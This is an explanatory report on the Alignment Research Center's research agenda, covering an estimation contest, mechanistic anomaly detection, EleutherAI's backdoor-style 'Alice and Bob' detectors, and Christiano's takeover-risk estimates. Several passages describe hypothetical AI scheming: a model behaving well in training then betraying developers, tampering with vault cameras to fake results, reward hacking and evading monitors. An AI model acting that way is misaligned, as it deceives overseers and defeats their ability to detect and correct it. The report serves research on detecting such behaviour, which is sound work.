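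One contestant found that flopscope counted the multiplications in one kind of matrix operation but not the additions, which nearly doubled the effective budget. They reported the bug and declared one of their own best scores invalid. AIcrowd later said it planned to address some of the problems contestants had reported and rescore the affected Phase 2 entries before the final evaluation.

How the new Phase 1 leader works is also unknown, though this case is more promising. Its error was about five times lower than that of a Kerdock design using similar compute. Two teams had noticed that each of the 129 groups of directions gives its own estimate, and that averaging these with the right weights for each network would be about five times more accurate than a plain average. Neither team could find the weights without looking at the answers. Jamesrahenry suspects that the leader did. If so,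 sampling would have led to a structural discovery after all, but the match between the two factors of five is weak evidence for this.

### A shape that favors the theory

The organizers' main public response to Phase 1 was to make the networks wider and shallower. AIcrowd wrote that the best methods had tended to be variations on sampling, and that this change would make cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error grows like (depth/width)^K, as ARC conjectures, the third-order error should have fallen by a factor of about 500. Measurements in two teams' write-ups imply a factor of roughly 270, which is fairly close given that the teams used different programs.

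In September 504aldo, a contestant working alone, published *Everything we tried*, the fullest account of a Phase 2 entry. The entry started from ARC's third-order algorithm, which in its published form would have needed 3.7 times the budget. Each layer adds its own departure from a bell curve, and the algorithm carries all of these forward separately. 504aldo reorganized the calculation to fit within half the budget without changing the method's third-order content.

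The next step nearly halved the error without extra computation. ARC's paper has a way to track part of the fourth-order information, but it would have used almost the whole compute budget. 504aldo found that multiplying the covariances between different neurons by a single number for each layer was a good substitute. These numbers came from fitting eight networks, and nobody has explained why the rule works. Another contestant tested it in a different program and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different quantities, and corrected a labeling mistake that the exchange had exposed. The rule could be a useful lead for a theorist or peculiar to one program.

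504aldo's entry was in tenth place out of 139 on September 10. It used a quarter of the compute budget and had a typical error of about 0.00015 per neuron. The leaders were slightly more accurate with about 60 percent as much compute, and 504aldo could not work out how. Their methods are probably mechanistic too, but this is a guess based on plain sampling being more than 400 times worse.

Phase 2 confirms that reasoning from the weights can beat sampling by a large margin on wide networks. It also shows that outsiders could greatly reduce the computation ARC's algorithm needs and improve its accuracy within a few weeks. It doesn't settle whether the same holds for deep networks, because the organizers picked a shape in which depth matters less. ARC said at the July town hall that it expected cumulant methods to beat carefully chosen samples in the long run, and that its most promising idea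 for deep networks was to use more computation on the few directions in which activations vary most.

### Contestants and their machines

In nearly all the late Phase 1 write-ups, participants disclosed that language models had run most of the experiments under human direction. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, test scripts and research log, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. One participant, who wrote an 82-page report on a Phase 1 entry, did not write or change any code in an editor during the competition.

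These programs needed supervision. One contestant saw a sudden improvement in score and asked a second model to check the work of GPT 5.5, which had fitted the estimator to the public test networks. Another team built a learned estimator around an attention mechanism and found after submitting it that training had left the mechanism with no effect. The mechanism accounted for 61 percent of the estimator's computation, and deleting it would have improved the score by a factor of 1.3.

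It's hard to say how much the models helped, since hardly anyone seems to have worked without them. They clearly made it easier to try things. One contestant listed 69 abandoned directions, another team 54 families of methods, and 504aldo 25 dead ends, each with a measurement. Some of these records should save ARC time. For example, 504aldo rebuilt the formulas from Team Puffi's sampling-based entry for the Phase 2 networks and got an error about 46 times higher than the new method's. Discarding the contributions of all but the four most recent layers was equally bad.

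Using the same models may also have made contestants think alike. Four teams built the complete Kerdock design, and jamesrahenry took such agreement as a sign that the structure was there to be found. The 82-page report suggests that the models might have been steering everyone toward similar ideas, though both explanations could be true.

### The score and the insight

In Phase 1, contestants could improve their leaderboard scores with work that added little to the theory. Besides well-spread inputs, they gained from fast matrix multiplication, skipping neurons that never fire, and rewriting programs to get identical results with fewer operations. Even some of the improvements to formulas were hard to learn from. The contestant pscamillo found that ARC's second-order method consistently overestimates, and cut its error threefold by multiplying its answers by about 0.992. Another team independently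 found almost the same constant, but nobody has derived it.

Phase 2 brought the score closer to what ARC wanted, but a gap remained. 504aldo's last real gain in accuracy came in the third of ten revisions, and the later ones halved the score by making the program more efficient. Some of that improvement came from finding that the contributions of earlier layers concentrate in fewer directions as they pass through the network, so a program can store them more compactly. The rest came from faster multiplication and better use of memory. After 504aldo released the code, someone counted 13 exact copies on the leaderboard. Another contestant changed only the size of the smallest block in the multiplication routine, which improved the score by 3.5 percent and moved the entry up fourteen places.

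The contribution prize only partly corrects for this. ARC planned to start with the write-ups of roughly the ten highest-scoring entries and reward the one in which new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. That works when mechanistic entries rank near the top, as they seem to have done in Phase 2. In Phase 1, Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator ranked far below the top ten, so ARC would have had to look further down the ranking to find it.

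The score prizes also gave leaders a reason to keep quiet. In the first version of the census, jamesrahenry cites a contestant who found 864 graded entries that scored better than their own, almost all undocumented. ARC has some protection because prizewinners must release their code under an open-source license, but code alone may not explain much, especially if a language model wrote it. A second leaderboard for programs that never run the network on sample inputs would have been a more direct remedy. It would have been awkward to enforce, but would have scored mechanistic ideas separately, even where sampling did better.

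## Experiments by other groups that took up ARC's ideas

Three and a half years before ARC gave its contestants an exact score to improve, it invited empirical researchers to help with a much vaguer problem, mechanistic anomaly detection. In ARC's November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano acknowledged that the theory was unfinished. The method depended on explanations of a model's behavior, and ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Christiano thought experiments could start anyway. Existing models were too weak to pose hard cases of ARC's original problem, getting a model to report what it knows, but they could already produce the same behavior for different reasons, and researchers could try to build detectors that told those reasons apart.

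### The right output for the wrong reason

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the aim as detecting bad behavior without having to know exactly what it looks like. In the vault example, the normal explanation for a picture of a safe diamond might be that the cameras receive light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the normal explanation no longer applies.

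More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on an input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over a trusted training set. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that made f vary in training. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Here a strange input is fine if the model handles it in the usual way, and an innocent-looking one is suspicious if the model doesn't.

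Nobody has to label the reasons as good or bad. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (95 percent of cases), a guard stopped the thief (4.95 percent), or someone tampered with the cameras (0.05 percent). The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones together account for at most 0.1 percent of cases. They therefore consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9 percent of cases. The first two reasons form such a set, and they don't explain a new case of tampering, so the detector flags it. The detector doesn't flag a new case in which the guard stops a thief, because every such set includes the guard.

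The detector would also flag a harmless reason that accounted for only 0.05 percent of cases. Christiano considered such false positives manageable. The more serious ones come from new situations. If the training data contained no robberies and the AI system then stopped a robber with a clever defense, the detector might flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

Christiano tentatively suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, whether nobody touches it or the system defends it well, but if a robber fakes both readings, they agree because of the robber's plan. A detector could therefore look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. Whether this works depends on what an explanation turns out to be, so ARC mostly set the idea aside.

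Researchers could run the suggested experiments without waiting for that. In one, they would train a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give unusually large outputs, and test whether a detector flagged inputs containing the trigger. Another would use a language model's natural behavior. The model may write that a character screams from fear or from excitement, and a detector trained only on frightened screams should flag the excited ones.

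*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) built on ARC's work but relied less on heuristic arguments. Jenner stated that he was not affiliated with ARC. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* listed experiments for others to try, and Xu commented on a draft.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried anomaly detection on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The paper cites Christiano's post as the source of the idea, but none of the three researchers lists an affiliation with ARC. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, funded two of them.

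Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that came with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it was Bob. The researchers then built detectors using only easy questions labeled Alice, and tested whether they could pick out the ones labeled Bob from hard questions with either name. As in the vault scenario, people can check the trusted examples, but the detector has to work on harder ones.

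A detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. To make this harder, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. This made detection worse, often much worse, on most tasks.

The simplest detectors measured how far a model's activations were from their usual values. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if part of the network's activations were replaced with, for example, their average. This is closer to ARC's idea because it takes into account how the activations affect the output.

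The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random Bob example as more suspicious than a random Alice example, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The table gives the average over detectors.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
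| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The low scores in the Llama column are partly due to Llama itself. It never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so the detectors had no difference to find there. It did learn the difference on populations and sentiment, but the average detector still did little or no better than guessing. The population task had a flaw, since the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and "false" for all the hard ones, but the same flaw did not stop detectors from working on Mistral. The clearest failure was on sentiment, where even the best detector scored only about 0.75 on either model.

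One of the successes is also doubtful. The detectors scored 0.88 on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders), even though Mistral had failed to learn Bob's behavior on that task. If the model answered both characters' questions in much the same way, a detector of unusual reasoning should have found little, so the detectors were probably responding to some trace of the name. This would fit another finding by the team, that detection worked well mainly when the model's average activations for the two characters were far apart.

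The more mechanistic methods had no clear advantage. On Mistral, the best detector based on attribution patching averaged 0.852, compared with 0.846 for the best one that used only activations. On Llama, the figures were 0.737 and 0.762. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reported that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat the simpler ones. One exception was sentence implication with Mistral, where a detector using attribution patching scored 0.957, while the same outlier test applied to the activations scored 0.513. That gap might be a useful lead, or it might stand out only because there were many comparisons.

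Detectors did better when they could also learn from unlabeled test examples, which included Bob's. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach could help a company that can tolerate a few failures while it improves its detector, but it is much less useful when a model's first failure might be catastrophic.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging and said the team was giving the work lower priority, though they might return to it with a significantly new approach. Johnston and colleagues thought the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

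### What the detectors lacked

EleutherAI's detectors learned what normal activations, or normal effects on the output, looked like and flagged departures from them. None used an explanation in ARC's sense. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes two weaknesses of applying outlier detection directly to activations. The method treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others, and the sign of trouble may not be a simple linear function of the activations. ARC hoped to find the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data, then look for outliers in those features. One such feature might be the product of three activations.

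The earlier example of six neurons whose outputs always multiply to +1 shows why that could matter. If the product were −1 on some input, the standard distance EleutherAI used would be the same as for normal inputs, because it depends only on averages and covariances, but a detector that tracked the product would catch the anomaly.

EleutherAI's results are therefore evidence against fairly simple outlier detection, not against ARC's full proposal. Nobody could have tested the full proposal, because ARC had no algorithm for finding the right features in a language model. Outside groups could start experiments before the theory was finished, but they had to use a substitute for this algorithm, the largest missing piece, and ARC learned little about the theory when the substitute failed.

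*Causal Scrubbing*, from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, offered a possible way to fill that gap. It treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the network's behavior. Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of a network for checking parentheses records only whether a string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. To test this, the researcher runs the network on one string but gives that part the activations it had on another string with the same answer to that question. If performance drops, the part must have carried information that the explanation left out.

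*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presented a way to measure how well an interpretation explains a behavior, a question they thought the field had neglected. Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a network that checks parentheses and to the induction mechanism that a small language model uses to continue repeated patterns.

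In a 2022 post, Christiano called causal scrubbing a plausible alternative to heuristic arguments. He wrote that it could fill the same step in ARC's plan and would probably run into similar difficulties. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Chan's coauthors, also commented on ARC's 2024 overview.

Causal scrubbing doesn't fit the standard ARC adopted later. It checks an explanation by running the network on sampled inputs, so an explanation could pass while missing a branch that no sample triggered. It also tests explanations people have already written, whereas ARC needs to find explanations automatically. It could still be useful for checking partial explanations, like ARC's account of five neurons in the 432-parameter AlgZoo network.

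Redwood researchers also built a benchmark that resembles the vault example more closely than the Alice and Bob setup does. Johnston and colleagues describe each example as a generated story with questions about what happened, a measurement that may be wrong, and the true answer. Developers get a trusted set of examples in which the measurements are known to be right, and have to detect false measurements elsewhere. A false measurement here is like a camera feed that shows the diamond in place after someone has stolen it.

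### Matolcsi on false alarms

Matolcsi's series on ARC's agenda includes a post on this problem, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. It begins with safe distillation, an easier case that ARC often studied. Developers have a trusted model that is very slow and an untrusted one that is fast. An anomaly is clearly defined here as any input on which the fast model does something the slow one would not. The detector must find anomalies in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one.

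ARC's rough idea was to match parts of the fast model with parts of the slow one. Matolcsi thought this looked hopeless. For example, the slow model might choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one might be a neural network that plays very well. The two would often choose the same move, but Matolcsi could not imagine which activations in the network would correspond to which steps of the search.

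Without a trusted model, false alarms become the main problem. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. ARC's researchers agreed that a detector based only on past examples would probably flag such a case. They expected false alarms only in outlandish situations, but Matolcsi suspected that a new kind of drill might be enough to cause one. Neither could test this because no algorithm existed.

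ARC's proposed solution relied on the tendency of half-finished tampering to look inconsistent. If a system really defends the diamond and someone deletes half of its actions, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If the system planned to fake two camera feeds and someone deletes half of that plan, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. A predictor that could forecast the results of partial plans might reveal the tampering in advance.

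Matolcsi found this clever but saw several ways it could fail. A system could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of its plan to hire them might produce no inconsistency. An honest system could also look guilty, because if the robber tries to fake the cameras and the AI system defends them all, deleting half of its defense would leave only some of them faked. ARC acknowledged this last problem and had no solution.

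Matolcsi also couldn't see why the idea needed heuristic explanations. Researchers could already delete parts of a plan or add noise to a model's activations and watch for contradictions. Matolcsi called such experiments very promising.

The hardest objection concerns deceptive alignment. Christiano had hoped that a model's betrayal would involve a different mechanism from its earlier good behavior. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it turns on its developers, its answers vary because of its strategy. Matolcsi replied that the reason for both behaviors might be the same, because a scheming model always does whatever helps it gain power, including behaving well in training. Both descriptions seem accurate. A detector would need to use Christiano's narrower description without also flagging every harmless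 change of plan, and Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed this had to be possible.

### What came back to ARC

In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false positives among the biggest objections. The researcher personally thought that the best case for ARC's work did not depend on anomaly detection, because a theory of explanations that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, and the planned applications could change. Christiano still seemed to think that ARC could resolve all the objections.

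By 2026 ARC had made anomaly detection a minor part of its plan. In 2022, about a third of its research had gone into how to use explanations to detect anomalies. Winer lists anomaly detection as optional, but says it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend) if it worked. Winer writes that the idea sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Winer had no idea how the method would work, and had the impression that nobody else at ARC did either. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside while it tried to explain why models get a low loss.

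*MAD Agenda*, an outside research plan, proposes concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress on anomaly detection. ARC had itself studied a formal version of the backdoor problem and proved some results about it, but that work does not yet precisely describe the problem of outputs that look good for the wrong reason.

ARC might get part of the benefit another way. In 2026 it suggested using a good estimator to estimate the probability that an incident would look terrible to someone who investigated it. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying". This fails if the model can also deceive the investigators, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

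There is little sign that the outside experiments changed ARC's theory. Winer attributes the agenda's recent development to the matching sampling principle, and the difficulty with anomaly detection to the lack of a clear formulation rather than to EleutherAI's results. Matolcsi's arguments had a more visible effect. The ARC researcher who conceded the point about brute facts wrote, "I have moved in your direction", and thought brute facts were worth working on to some extent in parallel.

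## Which parts of the work more researchers can take on

Working on brute facts in parallel, as the ARC researcher suggested, helps only if that work doesn't have to wait for the rest of the theory. Any research project gains less from extra people when more of its steps build on earlier ones.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment nonprofit, illustrated this with a toy example, not an estimate, in *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022). In his example, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. The project therefore takes 25 years with a staff of 200 or of 20,000. If powerful AI is 26 years away,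 researchers finish a year early. A development that brings powerful AI two years closer would make them finish a year late, even if it also completed all 900 divisible person-years at once.

Research rarely divides neatly into work that must be done in sequence and work that many people can share. Soares's examples of sequential work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The forum thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes both examples in a request for ways to divide such work anyway. But once Grothendieck had the main ideas, students and colleagues in Paris worked out and wrote up much of the theory. How much of ARC's work others can take on depends on how close ARC is to having its own main ideas.

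Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) describes effective research effort as depending on whichever is scarcer: researchers and computers, or the means to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. The matching sampling principle is one such means for ARC, because someone who has never heard of the SmartVault can take one type of network, look for an estimator, and compare its error with that of sampling.

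ARC has several possible sources of labor, each with different needs. New staff need supervision while they learn what ARC wants. Academics need a problem they can solve without learning the whole agenda. Empirical machine-learning researchers need something to build or measure that would produce results relevant to the theory. AI systems need a score to improve or a statement to prove, and a person who can tell whether the answer is useful.

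Training new staff is slow, but supervision time is probably not the main obstacle. MATS's description of ARC's 2026 places for fellows, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, lists all five of ARC's full-time researchers as mentors. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. If each mentor took two fellows, the group would triple in size, and each mentor would meet with fellows for about five hours a week. Thinking up suitable problems may be harder. ARC prefers fellows who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, which suggests that it often doesn't have one to give them.

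### Five ingredients at different stages

Winer lists five ingredients of ARC's plan: mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation, tools for finding structure as training adds it, a way to handle real-world data, something to align models to, and, optionally, anomaly detection.

Estimators are the easiest part of the work to give to other researchers. Winer calls this research "extremely parallelizable" and imagines asking one academic to extend ARC's method for MLPs to transformers, another to think about Turing machines (an idealized model of a computer), and a third to study a system from condensed-matter physics. Each community already understands its own kind of function and can check its estimates against sampling. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist describes being able to start on small problems of this sort during a two-week visit.

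Each new case still takes research. In an MLP, the activation function acts on one neuron at a time. A transformer also multiplies activations together and rescales some of the results to add up to 1, so extending cumulant propagation to transformers requires tracking many interacting quantities through a single step.

Winer says that ARC still learns something important from every new architecture, which is a good reason to study more of them. Ten groups might produce ten estimators in the time one group takes to produce one, but a few people would then have to understand all ten and find what they have in common. ARC has done this on a small scale, with the method that covers half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents.

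Finding structure in trained networks is much harder to divide among researchers, because ARC has no fully understood example to give a newcomer. Many groups could still try at once, but ten may do little better than one, because they would probably all lack the same idea. By comparison, if each of the ten had an independent 10 percent chance of fully explaining a toy example, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Winer says ARC has no good way of encoding structure and does not completely understand what to do when someone points it out. One good example on a simple model of computation might change that, and it could come from anyone.

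Outsiders would have to learn too much before they could work on real-world data. ARC's current estimators need a formula for the inputs, and reasoning about a chatbot's weights can't reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. Winer would let ARC learn such facts from samples. Training may have shaped the model to deceive people, but natural data has not been shaped that way, so ARC can treat the source of the data as a black box while it analyzes the model's internals. This argument is less convincing for inputs that attackers or other AI systems write.

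A simple case shows how much combining observed inputs with analysis of the network can improve an estimate. Suppose an input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the network gives a bad output whenever x is above 3. The mean is 0, but the tester doesn't know this. The true rate of bad outputs is about 1 in 740. If the tester runs the network on 100 observed inputs, they will usually see no bad output, and the typical error in the estimated rate is about 270 percent of the true rate. If they instead use the 100 inputs to estimate the mean, then work out from the network how often a bell curve with that mean leads to a bad output, the typical error falls to about a third of the true rate. All of this improvement depends on knowing the curve's shape far from its center, and nobody knows that for ordinary text.

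ARC has spent very little time on such problems, but Winer reports that within a few months it went from not knowing how to approach them to having a series of bounded technical questions. Winer thinks ARC could, with some effort, separate out pieces for academics to work on. This may be the next part of the agenda that more researchers can take on, and it needs a clear write-up at least as much as a new theorem.

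ARC also needs a mathematically defined function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. No concise set of rules captures morality, so current proposals defer to people's judgment. Winer favors an AI that keeps its user safe and helps them learn about the world, following their present wishes in both, and leaves hard questions to their future self. But an AI managing someone's savings could win a favorable judgment by investing well or by writing reassuring reports, and the score should reward only the investing.

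Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. Working on it requires a strong understanding of how ARC's methods would operate and at least a decent knowledge of alignment research in general, and few people have both. ARC also won't be able to test an answer for years. A reader of *Returning to ARC* doubted that such questions could be answered from a model's weights at all. Whether an employee acted as a manager intended, for example, depends on the purpose of the request, the manager's own mistakes and the effects on other people. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to treat the score as a separate ingredient, as Winer does, although somebody still has to define it.

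Anomaly detection is not ready to divide either, since nobody has stated the problem precisely enough to hand over.

### Work for people who train networks

Most of the work ARC can give to others today is therefore mathematical. MATS lists experience running experiments on small networks among the "optional extras" for ARC's fellows. Most of the projects are primarily theoretical, such as developing estimation algorithms or finding counterexamples to them. Fewer involve some empirical work, such as implementing a proposed algorithm to check how well it performs.

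Besides checking finished algorithms, an empirical researcher could study how the accuracy of the estimates changes during training. They could train a small MLP on a simple task, save its weights at a hundred points, and apply cumulant propagation to each copy. Long sampling runs would supply the true averages for comparison. If the estimate stayed accurate until the network learned a particular rule and then went wrong within a few steps, ARC would know where to look for the structure that the advice must describe. If the error instead grew steadily from the start, correcting the estimator after each training step might be harder than ARC hopes. Winer already cites a network far from the estimate for random weights as an example of something that must have a structural reason.

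If an experiment found a network on which an estimator fails, ARC could use the result without changing its standards. Under its builder-breaker rules, evidence that networks usually behave well carries little weight, but such a network is a counterexample, whether a theorist constructs it or a training run produces it.

People with the same skills could also continue to analyze the AlgZoo networks by hand, write a faster program for cumulant propagation, or plant hidden triggers in small language models, which ARC's 2024 experiment did not include. That is enough work for a few small teams. A method that worked on even one kind of trained network would create far more, since people would have to test it on other tasks, architectures and ways of training.

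### Christiano's reasons for returning

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 to advance its central research agenda, and planned to focus mainly on that for six months. Hilton stayed as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. These methods are meant to influence how models generalize from their training, prevent malicious behavior by monitoring and restricting models, or detect misalignment through tests.

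He worries that the methods could fail together. Training may produce models that pursue reward no matter how developers adjust the details, which would defeat every attempt to influence generalization. Monitoring may stop working once people can't recognize a harmful action even when another AI points it out. Developers might learn from tests that a model is misaligned but have no way to fix it.

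Developers could then slow down, but Christiano expects that to gain them months or years, not decades, and expects immediate emergencies to occupy much of people's attention. AI systems would help, though he thinks their strategic and conceptual work may still be "slop". He therefore wants to develop a new approach in advance and considers ARC's the most promising single backup plan. ARC wants to calculate how a model would behave in situations that developers can't stage, and to train against that calculation, whereas other researchers adjust training and hope that good behavior carries over to new situations. Christiano argues that ARC's approach would probably work even if all competitive training led to reward-seeking models.

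He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't answer. Counting some smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

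The steps between those two figures are only sketched, but a rough calculation helps in judging them. If success would halve the risk, and the smaller benefits are left out, ARC's present work would have to raise the chance of success by four percentage points to reduce the risk by 2 percent. So the estimate depends both on whether the work can succeed and on whether anyone else would do it in time.

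Christiano also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its current bet is specific enough for evidence to refute. He did not name a result that would make ARC stop. Without one, a year of partial progress could look like a reason to continue. The closest thing to a criterion is Winer's remark that continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag.

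Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly over the following months and planned another hiring round for researchers. He described two jobs in detail, neither of them for a theorist. A chief of staff would run hiring and most of the organization outside research. An automation lead would build tools for using AI in ARC's research, obtain access to models and computing, and see that ARC automated its own work as quickly as possible. On its hiring page, ARC is more tentative about hiring automation engineers and gives no timetable. Its team page lists five researchers, which doesn't yet amount to rapid growth, but the list leaves out visitors, and the note ARC published on December 4 has nine authors.

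By then Christiano had become more worried that time might be short. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down.

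These forecasts limit how much hiring can help. A visitor who arrives early in 2027, stays for the usual ten weeks and then joins the staff might be working independently by summer. If superintelligence comes that autumn, ARC will have gained a few months of work by hiring them. Hiring helps much more if superintelligence takes longer, which is still more likely by Christiano's figures. But if finding structure takes a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, ARC can't make up for lost time with a larger staff, as in Soares's toy model.

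### The case for working elsewhere

In the comments on his announcement, Christiano conceded much of the case against joining ARC. He believes that modern AI systems don't push existing safety methods to their limits, and that developers could significantly reduce the risk of takeover by pushing those methods harder. He thinks it fairly likely that the methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but that developers will implement them poorly and an AI will take over anyway. He called this "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC", and added that a technical person should work on reducing that risk by default.

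ARC's director also wrote that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research, with "a bit of effort" going to fundamentally new methods such as those ARC is searching for.

More people can also work on existing methods. Developers need training environments that don't reward cheating, monitors for models in everyday use, and better tests for misalignment. An engineer can often try an improvement and see the result within days. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team now chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage and measures progress through empirical feedback.

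One commenter objected instead that Christiano was too optimistic, arguing that none of the alignment techniques in use has a chance of scaling much further and that most of what companies call alignment is more reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behavior. If so, existing methods are far more than 30 percent likely to break down, and a backup plan is more valuable. Christiano replied that he counted such adjustments among the existing techniques and was more optimistic about them, but did not argue the point.

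How much a researcher gives up by working on ARC's program depends on what else they could do. A mathematician who has never trained a model gives up little by working on an estimator, while an engineer who could improve the monitoring of a widely used model gives up much more and would find less to do at ARC. The argument against adding researchers is also weaker for a small increase than for a large one. ARC has five full-time researchers, so it could grow several times over and still take up only the small amount of effort that Christiano recommends.

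### AI systems as research labor

AI systems may take over much of the divisible work before ARC can hire people to do it. ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about six months, and about a person-year of effort, on the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least slightly better than sampling. They were about to release their paper when the internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. Hilton and colleagues call this use of effort a strategic mistake, even given what ARC knew beforehand, because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for systems that are even better at technical problems.

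AI systems complicate the plan of giving subproblems to academics. An outsider who doesn't know the whole agenda needs a precise problem and a clear test of success, which an AI system can also use. The easier a problem is to give to an outside mathematician, the more likely a model is to solve it first. Academics may still be valuable because they know which questions in their field are worth asking.

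The failed conjecture was partly an attempt to make ARC's research easier to automate. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so an AI system told only to find accurate estimators might return a clever form of sampling. If a mechanistic estimator could always strictly beat sampling, ARC might have found such estimators just by searching for that advantage, which can be defined formally. The counterexample rules out the strongest version of this hope. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods also often beat random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still find the target helpful at times, but a person still has to look at the algorithm and decide whether it is mechanistic.

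Other research shows how much AI systems can already do when a problem has a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to reduce, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities.

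Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The time limit probably favored the agents, since people would normally spend much longer developing such a method, but labs can run many agents at once, and people's time is scarcer.

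Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks can measure them. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC started with. On such tasks, an automated researcher could make mistakes that its human judges miss. Progress on estimators for random networks is clearly measurable. Progress on the AlgZoo networks is partly measurable, because anyone can measure an estimate's error but someone must still judge whether the method is mechanistic. There is no score for choosing what to align to or for supplying the missing definition of anomaly detection.

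ARC's counterexample led to both kinds of work. ARC could verify the proof in Lean without relying on anyone's judgment. Its researchers then had to study the construction closely enough to decide that it revealed a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. They also had to decide how much it counted against the rest of the agenda, and concluded that it counted only a little. More machine-made proofs would give them more of these decisions to make, and making them well requires the broad knowledge of ARC's aims that newcomers take longest to acquire.
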